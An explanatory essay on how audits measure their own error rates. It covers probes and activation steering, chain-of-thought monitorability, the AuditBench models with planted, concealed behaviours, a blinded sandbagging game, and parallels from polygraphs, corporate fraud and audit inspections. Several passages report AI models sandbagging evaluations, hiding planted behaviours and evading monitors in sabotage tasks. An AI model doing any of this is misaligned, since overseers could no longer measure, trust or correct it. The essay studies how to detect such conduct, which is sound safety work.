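If the probe still succeeds on the balanced applications, that layer holds information about the neighbourhood, but the network might not use it. The auditor can test whether it does by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the decision changes.

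A probe's failure to find information is also hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the chatbot's internals whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, they regard this as stronger evidence against flattery than any collection of impartial replies. The strength of that evidence depends on the classifier, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated pattern or at a layer nobody examined.

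### A probe for urgent medical cases

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study the mistakes of Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba language model with public weights. The researchers gave the model 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Its written replies flagged 65 of the 144, or 45.1 per cent. The researchers then fitted probes at each of the model's 28 layers, and the best had an AUROC of 0.982, or 98.2 per cent. They subtracted the 45.1 per cent from this and reported a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

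The subtraction compares different things. AUROC measures how well the scores rank the cases, while the share of hazards flagged also depends on how readily the model flags a case. A system that ranked every hazardous case above every harmless one would have an AUROC of 1. If it flagged only its top 65 cases, it would find 45 per cent of the hazards, and the same subtraction would give a gap of 55 points. The 45.1 per cent is also probably too low, because the researchers' keyword search of the replies missed some warnings. A better search raised it to 72.9 per cent.

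The probe may also have detected where each case came from rather than whether it was hazardous. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognized only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83, which could explain much, but not all, of the probe's 0.982. Even at the third layer, before most of the model's processing, the AUROC was 0.954. The probes may therefore have relied more on the wording of the cases than on any judgement the model had formed about them.

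Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model's mistakes by changing its activations. Their most successful attempt added a large multiple of the average difference in activations between the hazardous cases the model had detected and those it had missed. This corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had previously detected. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses and caused 5 new ones, no better than a random direction. They ran out of computing time before they could compare the stronger version with a random direction.

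In another attempt, Basu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a larger set of features. It found 3,695 features associated with hazardous cases, but changing the top 20 didn't correct any of the missed hazards or cause the model to miss any it had caught. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The intervention may also have been too weak to test anything. In either case, an auditor who had only the list of features would not know which ones affected the replies.

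### What people report about their reasons

An auditor can also ask for an explanation, but the explanation is another output, and the process that produces it may differ from the one that produced the decision. Konrad, Adam and colleagues point out in *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) that American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A regulator said in 2022 that this requirement also applied to decisions by complex algorithms, but it later withdrew that guidance.

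The auditor can test such a reason. If the letter cites a low income, the auditor submits a copy of the application with a higher one. If the lender still refuses no matter how high the income is, low income can't be the whole reason. If the lender approves the copy, income mattered, but changing the address to a southern one might also have led to approval.

People can give false reasons without meaning to. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had influenced them, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and instead name a cause that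 seems plausible, which an outside observer could do equally well.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can reliably report what they are attending to during a task or immediately afterwards. Their reports are less reliable when they are asked why they did something, or about events long past, because they then have to infer the answer. The shoppers had probably never attended to position, so they had nothing to report about it.

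An examiner who suspects that a candidate memorized a leaked paper can apply this advice by setting a new problem and asking the candidate to think aloud while solving it. The examiner learns more from this than from a later account of how the candidate usually solves such problems. But Ericsson and Simon's conditions concern what people are able to report, and a candidate who can report their thinking accurately can still lie about it.

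### Whether written reasoning reveals what influenced the answer

A model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, because the model writes it before the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested how much it reveals by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

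A model can use a hint like this without writing anything down. A harder task may require it to write out the steps, and its reasoning would then be more informative. The experiment therefore confirms that written reasoning can omit an influence, but it doesn't show that such reasoning is useless.

Developers now rely on this reasoning in their own checks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, says the company monitors complete records of the model's internal use, including the chain of thought. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses "monitorability" to mean how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI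 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it deliberately did badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected in sabotage tasks too. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also notes that the worrying results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

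OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The fall in monitorability makes this result harder to interpret. If the flags depended on the written reasoning, and the monitors caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the number of flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol. A count based only on actions, such as files deleted without permission, would avoid this problem. OpenAI's other tests also point to better alignment.

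Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way of monitoring AI agents. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

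OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Probes are one candidate, since they don't depend on what the model writes, but an auditor would first have to rule out the kind of mistake that may have affected the medical probe.

### Whether understanding the internals should decide deployment

Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence from inside a model is valuable, but they reject the demand that it should decide whether anyone may use the model. They call this demand the open-box fallacy. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain works. It relies on her training and exams, on monitoring of her results, and on the power to stop her. Konrad and colleagues would similarly approve an AI system for one particular use, and only if six conditions hold:

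- The approval covers a defined domain.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors the system after release.
- A named party is accountable.
- People affected can appeal.
- There is a procedure for withdrawing approval.

Meeting one condition well can't make up for failing to meet another. Konrad and colleagues point out that even established regimes have gaps. In one review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, only 62 had documents that included a forward-looking study of their performance after release.

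They support their argument with the 53-point gap from Basu and colleagues, which their abstract describes as lying between "internal representations and output correction". But neither of the two numbers behind the gap measures correction. Basu and colleagues corrected at most 24 per cent of misses, which would have been better evidence that understanding a model doesn't let people fix it. Even that result comes from one task and one model, and the methods they used change activations while the model is running. Retraining the model might work better.

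The main argument doesn't depend on the figure. Code that ignores neighbourhoods may still misread incomes, and an applicant refused by mistake needs a way to appeal, which even full knowledge of the code doesn't provide.

The argument is weaker where nobody can check the outputs independently. Refused loans leave no repayment record, and a system that can detect tests can pass them all. Konrad and colleagues concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a model with deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. Yet none of their six conditions requires it. A regulator using their list could require inspection for systems that can't be verified from their outputs. The lender would then have to open its software to inspection to support its claim about neighbourhoods, and would still need an appeals procedure before using the software.

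## Measuring how often the auditor is right

Suppose a regulator makes lenders open their software, and an auditor inspects one lender's program and reports no sign that it uses applicants' neighbourhoods. How much applicants can trust that report depends on how often the auditor misses such a rule. If the auditor misses four out of five, most lenders that use one will get a clean report too.

### What a clean report is worth

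Suppose 100 of 1,000 lenders secretly use the neighbourhood, and the auditor detects 60 per cent of these faulty lenders but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. The auditor flags 60 faulty lenders and passes 40. Of the 900 sound lenders, the auditor flags 90 and passes 810. So 850 lenders receive a clean report, and 40 of them are faulty. A clean report therefore only about halves the chance of a fault, from 10 per cent to 4.7 per cent.

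With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, the chance that a lender with a clean report is faulty is

*b*(1 − *d*) / (*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

The table keeps *b* and *f* at 10 per cent and varies the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 8.0% | 25% |
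| 60% | 4.7% | 40% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |

If an auditor flags faulty and sound lenders equally often, as in the first row, its reports give no information about which lenders are faulty. The auditor must detect about 92 per cent of faulty lenders to reduce the chance that a lender with a clean report is faulty to 1 per cent. Even at a 60 per cent detection rate, most flagged lenders are sound, so the regulator should investigate further before fining anyone.

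If a second auditor has the same error rates, makes mistakes independently of the first and also finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 2.1 per cent. But two auditors who submit the same kinds of paired applications will tend to miss the same rules, so the second report adds little.

The regulator can also use the error rates to estimate the base rate. If the auditors flag a share *q* of all lenders, the base rate is (*q* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). In the example they flag 15 per cent, which gives 0.05/0.50, or 10 per cent. The estimate is rough when there are few lenders. With 200 of them, chance alone could easily move *q* by 5 percentage points, which would move the estimated base rate by 10.

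### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

When faults are very rare, even a fairly accurate test mostly flags cases that have none. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, showed this for polygraph screening of government employees, where most of the people flagged would be innocent. A polygraph, or lie detector, records changes in heart rate and other bodily processes while a person answers questions.

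The calculation in the National Academies' 2002 summary assumes that an agency tests 10,000 employees, that 10 of them are spies, and that none of the spies tries to beat the test. If the agency sets the test to catch 80 per cent of spies, eight spies fail and two pass. About 1,600 people fail in total, and only 1 in 200 of them is a spy. If the agency sets the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, two spies fail and eight pass. An employee who passes this version has a 0.08 per cent chance of being a spy, compared with 0.1 per cent before the test. The Council's committee considered both results unacceptable.

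The same test would be more useful to police with a short list of suspects. If 25 of 100 suspects are guilty, 20 of the guilty and about 12 of the innocent fail at the more sensitive setting, so nearly two thirds of those who fail are guilty. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the base rate here is 250 times as high.

The National Research Council collected 52 sets of laboratory data on the polygraph and found a median accuracy index of 0.86. The index is the same as the AUROC, so 0.5 would be guessing. Laboratory researchers can calculate it because they know who is lying, often because they asked some of the volunteers to commit a mock crime and deny it. An agency screening its staff can't calculate it for its own tests because it doesn't know which of them are spies.

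### Planting faults on purpose

Auditors can create the missing list by planting faults, which means inserting defects on purpose so that somebody knows the right answers. A colleague of the lender's auditor could write 40 versions of a lending program and put a neighbourhood rule into 20 of them. The auditor then examines all 40 without knowing which are faulty, or how many. If the auditor flags 12 of the 20 faulty versions and 2 of the 20 sound ones, the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent and the estimated false positive rate is 10 per cent.

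Forty programs give only rough estimates. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 36 to 81 per cent for the detection rate and 1 to 32 per cent for the false positive rate. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the chance of a fault after a clean report could be anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent.

Sound versions are as important to the test as faulty ones. An auditor who flags everything detects 100 per cent of the faulty versions, and testers can discover that the flags are uninformative only by including sound ones.

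A detection rate also applies only to a particular kind of fault. For example, Jacob and Levitt's method for finding cheating teachers flagged a much larger share of the classes with large alterations than of those with small ones, so it has no single detection rate.

Programmers also plant bugs in a program to estimate how many real ones remain. If a tester finds 12 of 20 planted bugs, the detection rate is 60 per cent. If the same search finds 30 real bugs, the program had an estimated 50, and about 20 remain. This method works only if the real bugs are as easy to find as the planted ones.

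### AuditBench

Until recently, researchers had only a handful of AI models with planted faults, too few to compare auditing methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adds 56, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, others slightly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models to conceal the behaviour when asked about it, at two strengths, which makes four models per behaviour.

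The auditor was also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller ones. It questioned each target until it had written a fixed amount of text, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target with each set of tools.

| Tools given to the investigator | Runs with a correct guess |
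|---|---|
| Plain chat only | 35.5% |
| Plain chat, plus having the target continue raw text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Plain chat, plus having the target write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Plain chat, plus writing the start of the target's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Plain chat, plus any one of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
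| Plain chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Plain chat, plus changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work only with the model's text. Tools that read or change the model's internals did less well, and their effect depended on the target model. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models given the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

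Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need access to the internals, and these results don't refute them, because the investigator often failed to use what a tool gave it. In one case, the planted behaviour was to write code that merely reproduced the expected test answers. A tool that reads activations found features connected with the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation without the helper, the investigator never used it. The success rates therefore describe this investigator with these tools, and a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

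A tool can also mislead the investigator. When the researchers shifted a target's activations towards honesty, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them.

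How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the investigator's success rate more than the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, compared with 22.2 per cent on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. That difference of 29 points is larger than the 22.5 points between plain chat and the best tool.

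The 58.0 per cent can't go into the formula for a clean report. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so there is no false positive rate. An investigator that must always make ten guesses also can never return a clean report, and a developer who received those guesses would have to find out which one, if any, was right. An investigator that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71 per cent of the time. The list is now public, so a future investigator could score well just because its training data included it.

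The figures are also less certain than you would expect from 896 runs for each set of tools, because those runs covered only 14 behaviours. Success varied greatly between behaviours, so a different 14 could give a quite different average. The researchers also used 12 of the 56 models to develop the tools, which may have made the tools look somewhat better than they would on new models.

### A blinded game about concealed ability

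An audit game can measure false positives only if it includes sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with the research organization FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. Sandbagging means that a model performs below its real ability in a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

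A red team and a blue team each had three or four people. The red team prepared five models, training two to conceal some of their ability and leaving the other three able to do their best. The blue team had to work out which models were concealing ability. The red team could also give any model harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

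In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three sound ones. This was largely because they relied on transcripts and prompts, and the oddities made sound models look suspicious. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the oddities also triggered them.

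In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours with the same five models and could now train them. They hadn't been told their first-phase results. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. A model can do better after seeing an example because it had been holding back, or because the example showed it what kind of answer was wanted. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the training to developers as a way to remove possible sandbagging. A developer who wants to know a model's full ability can train it this way without finding out whether it was sandbagging, but an auditor who has to answer that question still needs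 a way to tell the two causes of improvement apart.

One correct answer in five doesn't show that such audits are worse than guessing, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19 per cent of the time. In the first phase, the blue team found one of the two sandbagging models, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent. Even counting an earlier practice game with five simpler models, there were only ten models and one blue team, which Taylor and colleagues say is too few to estimate any rate. The game does show that a skilled team can spend 160 hours on five models and flag every sound one as sandbagging, at least when somebody has set out to mislead them.

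### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted faults is useful only if the auditor would detect natural faults at about the same rate. There are reasons to expect planted faults in AI models to be either easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Planted faults may be easier to find because planting leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely. The best tool in AuditBench, which has the target model continue raw text, may also have benefited from the planting. It succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, possibly because such models reproduce parts of those documents. A model that starts flattering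 users because they rated flattering answers highly has no documents about its flattery to reproduce.

Taylor and colleagues note that when a red team trains a model directly to underperform, the fault may be harder to detect than one that arises by accident. A model that decided for itself to hold back might write down its reasons, which an auditor could read. But it might also adapt to the auditor's methods, and a single correct answer might not be enough to restore its performance.

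The polygraph has a similar problem. A volunteer who lies about a mock crime has little to lose, while a spy could go to prison and may have trained to beat the test. Criminal investigations are more realistic, but an investigator can ask a suspect about a specific event, such as a theft, while someone screening employees for spies may not know of any event to ask about. The National Academies' news release, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), says that much of the evidence on accuracy comes from investigations of specific events.

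Auditors can partly deal with this by planting several kinds of fault and reporting a separate detection rate for each. Suppose the lender's auditor finds 95 per cent of crude rules that mark down every northern applicant, but only 20 per cent of rules that also depend on the applicant's job. If half the planted rules are of each kind, the average detection rate is 57.5 per cent. If the base rate and the false positive rate are both 10 per cent, this average gives a 5 per cent chance of a fault after a clean report. But the chance is 0.6 per cent if real lenders use only crude rules, and 9 per cent if they use only the subtler ones, which is close to the 10 per cent chance without an audit. A reader who sees both detection rates can judge which kind of rule this lender would be more likely to use.

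### Undetected fraud after Arthur Andersen

Nobody can plant frauds in large companies to see whether auditors find them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) instead uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate a detection rate for naturally occurring frauds. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms and audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. It collapsed soon after its client Enron, an energy company, became the centre of an accounting scandal in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

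The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, each with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because this misconduct began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, the scrutiny couldn't have deterred it.

The estimate depends on two assumptions:

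- Before the collapse, misconduct was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies.
- After the collapse, all of it came to light at the former Andersen clients.

If both are true, the detection rate in normal times is the share of other companies caught divided by the share of former Andersen clients caught. For example, the reported figures imply that about 4.9 per cent of the other companies and 14.4 per cent of the former Andersen clients had to correct accounts for reasons more serious than clerical errors, which gives a detection rate of 0.34.

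The ratio was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, based on only 21 cases. It was 0.47 for securities fraud in general, meaning false or missing information that led shareholders to sue, and 0.52 for enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dyck and colleagues think the second assumption is most plausible for the first two measures, because new auditors would be good at finding bad accounts but not, say, secret price-fixing. Pooling those two gives their best estimate, a detection rate of 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

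They then divided the known frauds by this rate, using the earlier formula for the base rate with no false positives. From 1998 to 2005, an average of 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that eventually came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives about 10 per cent, with an interval from 7 to 14. The same calculation gives 41 per cent for misreporting beyond clerical errors, but the researchers caution that much of it may be minor. The securities frauds are also only alleged, because the cases were settled before any court decided whether the companies had intended to deceive.

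By these estimates, about 7 per cent of the companies without an exposed fraud were committing one in an average year. That is only 3 percentage points below the 10 per cent rate for all companies, so a clean record was weak evidence that a company was not committing fraud.

Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of fraud a lower bound because the extra scrutiny probably missed some fraud. If it exposed only 80 per cent of the misconduct at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.27 and nearly 13 per cent of companies would be committing securities fraud. But the estimate could also be too high if the first assumption is wrong. If Andersen's clients had committed one and a half times as much fraud as other companies, the detection rate would be 0.5 and about 7 per cent of companies would be committing fraud.

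The researchers therefore checked the first assumption by comparing the two groups from 1998 to 2000 on eight measures of misconduct or its likelihood. Andersen's clients weren't significantly worse on any of them. The researchers also repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had presumably faded. Former Andersen clients were then caught at almost the same rate as others for SEC enforcement and slightly less often for corrected accounts. For securities fraud the ratio was 0.63. With only 53 cases, that could easily be chance, but there could also be a real difference between the groups.

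The estimate also depends on the method. If the researchers had divided the known securities frauds by 0.47, the ratio for securities fraud itself, they would have estimated that 7 per cent of companies were committing it. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. The evidence supports the conclusion that most fraud went undetected better than it supports any exact figure.

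### What inspections of auditors measure

After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors examine some of a firm's audits. They record a serious deficiency if the auditor lacked enough suitable evidence for its opinion on the accounts or the controls over them. These are called Part I.A deficiencies, after the section of the inspection report that lists them.

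The PCAOB published the latest results for the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. The table uses figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Deficient in 2025 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| EY | 64 | 5% | 28% | 37% |
| PwC | 64 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
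| KPMG | 64 | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| BDO | 29 | 34% | 60% | 86% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. For all six firms it was 13 per cent in 2025, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession. The PCAOB put the 2024 rate across every firm it inspected higher, at 39 per cent. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in a separate programme for audits of brokerage firms, inspectors found fault with 66 per cent of the audits they examined in 2025.

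These percentages measure how often auditors' work was deficient, not how often they reached the wrong conclusion. An audit is deficient if the auditor never checked the stock in a warehouse, even if the stock is all there, while an auditor who checked everything the standards require can still miss a skilful forgery. Among the 312 audits inspected at the six firms, the Center for Audit Quality counts only one that was linked to a later correction of the company's accounts. The other 311 sets of accounts may contain errors that nobody has found yet. The inspections also can't be used to calculate what share of misstated accounts auditors detect, because the inspectors don't know which companies' accounts were misstated.

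PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG that it selects some audits at random but most by risk. Difficult audits are therefore probably overrepresented in the percentages, and the rate for all of a firm's audits may be lower.

Inspectors can also miss deficiencies, so the reported rate may fall either because auditors have improved or because inspectors are reporting fewer of the deficiencies that exist. EY attributes its own result to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. But if 26 per cent of the inspected Big Four audits were deficient in both 2024 and 2025, reported rates of 20 and 8 per cent would mean that inspectors reported 77 per cent of the deficient audits in 2024 and only 31 per cent in 2025.

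CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) treats the second explanation as plausible. The fall is too large to be chance, and the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 per cent in 2025. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. Audit firms can dispute a draft report before publication, and the final reports on the Big Four are dated up to nine weeks apart, which could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process confidential. It suggests that companies ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report.

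Planted faults could also help here. Every year, the PCAOB could give its inspectors a few audit files from which a colleague had removed essential evidence, mixed in with complete ones. If the inspectors kept finding the same share of the planted gaps while the rate for real audits fell, the fall was probably not caused by less thorough inspections. The PCAOB would have to track each planted gap through to the final report, because the published rate would also fall if the board removed findings its inspectors had made.

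## Writing the verdict and keeping it current

An auditor that has measured its own error rates can report them next to the result they qualify. Most people will never see the auditor's files, so the wording of the verdict determines what they believe about the lender.

### Two verdicts on the lender

The table gives a defensible and an overstated verdict on the same audit. All the figures are invented. The auditor generated 3,000 random applicants from public statistics and openly submitted each application twice, once with a northern address and once with a southern one. It then submitted 300 more pairs covertly. The decisions matched in every pair.

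| Part of the verdict | Defensible | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claim is that the neighbourhood plays no part in the decisions of version 4.2, in use throughout March, on applications submitted one at a time. We found no evidence against it. | The lender does not discriminate by neighbourhood. |
| Access | We saw decisions on applications we wrote, and the dates of software changes, which the company that runs the servers confirmed. We did not see the software. | The lender cooperated fully. |
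| Rival explanations | Within the limits below, the results exclude a penalty for northern addresses and one for northern dock workers. We did not test for rules that depend on the month or on earlier applications. | Only fair treatment can explain the results. |
| Sample | With 95 per cent confidence, the address changes the decision for fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants of the kind we invented. | After 6,600 applications, we are 95 per cent certain that the software is fair. |
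| Test recognition | The limit of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the software did not treat our open applications differently. The covert pairs alone give a limit of 1 in 100. | Covert checks confirmed that the lender treats tests like any other application. |
| Error rates | In a blinded trial of this method, we found 19 of 20 general rules about neighbourhoods and 4 of 20 rules limited to one uncommon job. We wrongly flagged 2 of 20 sound programs. | Our team has 15 years' experience. |
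| Untested assumptions | Our invented applicants resemble real ones, and the lender recognized none of the covert applications. | None stated. |

"Discriminate" covers more than the auditor tested, because a rule against all dock workers would pass every paired test and still mainly affect people in the north. The defensible claim also includes a version and a month, so the lender can't use it to advertise software written in April.

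A lender can answer every question promptly and still keep its software closed, so "cooperated fully" doesn't describe the evidence. The overstated verdict also rules out explanations that nobody listed or tested.

The 6,600 applications give only 3,300 comparisons, because each decision is informative only when compared with its twin. It is also wrong to say "95 per cent certain that the software is fair", because the confidence level is not the probability that the software is fair.

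The covert check could easily have missed a rule that affects 1 in 1,000 applicants. If the software recognized all the open applications as tests and none of the covert ones, only the 300 covert pairs could have exposed such a rule, and they had a 26 per cent chance of doing so.

The blinded trial shows that the method finds general rules well and narrow ones badly, so someone worried about a particular occupation can see that the verdict offers little reassurance. The team's fifteen years of experience don't show how many faults it missed.

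Stating the untested assumptions helps people who know something the auditor doesn't. For example, a former employee who knows that the lender keeps a list of auditors' IP addresses can see at once which part of the verdict to doubt.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, recommends similar contents for reports on AI companies. The auditor should list what it excluded and why, including any access it was refused, and explain its reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. The company can publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. Under that rule, the lender could shorten the verdict, but not to the version in the right-hand column.

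### Reasonable assurance and audit opinions

Financial auditors express their verdicts in standard terms. An audit gives reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Auditing standards don't attach a percentage to that level. A review involves less work, mainly questions to managers and comparisons of figures, and gives limited assurance. The reviewer says only that nothing came to light to suggest a material misstatement.

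An audit can end in four types of opinion, and each has a counterpart at the lender:

- An unqualified, or clean, opinion states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. The lender's auditor would say that the evidence supports the claim for the whole of March.
- A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular matter. The server company might have no records for the last week of March, so the auditor would exclude that week.
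- An adverse opinion states that the accounts as a whole are not fair. The auditor would give one if many borderline pairs got different decisions.
- A disclaimer states that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence for an opinion. This would be the right response if the lender blocked the auditor's applications after the first 50.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without good reason, and cites financial auditing standards as a precedent. But under those standards, missing evidence normally leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, while an adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong. A lender that refuses access may be hiding a rule or protecting a trade secret, and an auditor who issues a disclaimer can report the refusal without guessing the reason. The regulator can still bar a lender with a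 disclaimer from using its software.

### Safety cases

Unlike an audit opinion, which gives little of the reasoning behind it, a safety case requires the developer to set its reasoning out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about using them for frontier AI "nascent".

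The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends a version for software called a dependability case. It has three requirements:

- **Explicit claims.** The developer states which properties the system will have, under what conditions, and how dependably, preferably as a number. A rail signal might be allowed to show a wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million, because a wrong "go" can kill people.
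- **Evidence.** The developer shows how tests and analysis support each claim. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build.
- **Expertise.** Developers may choose their own methods, so they need to know the best existing ones and have good reasons for departing from them.

The Council preferred this to certifying that developers had followed a prescribed process. In a factory, a sample of the goods indicates how good the process is, and so how good the unsampled goods are. But software developers rarely make the same thing twice, and even an excellent process can produce a badly flawed program.

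The developer first shows that the software meets its specification, then that meeting the specification achieves what people need. An accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993 shows how the second step of this argument can fail. An Airbus A320 landed in heavy winds and slid on water for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on. It ran off the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died, and dozens were injured.

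As specified, the software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gears were compressed. This rule was meant to block reverse thrust only in the air, which would work only if a plane with either gear uncompressed was always flying. The Council suggests that a dependability case might have revealed that this assumption was false.

At the lender, the developer could show from the code that the software gives the neighbourhood no weight. But if the lender's staff review borderline applications and can see the address, the neighbourhood can still affect the final decision even when the software meets its specification. The case would also need evidence about the staff.

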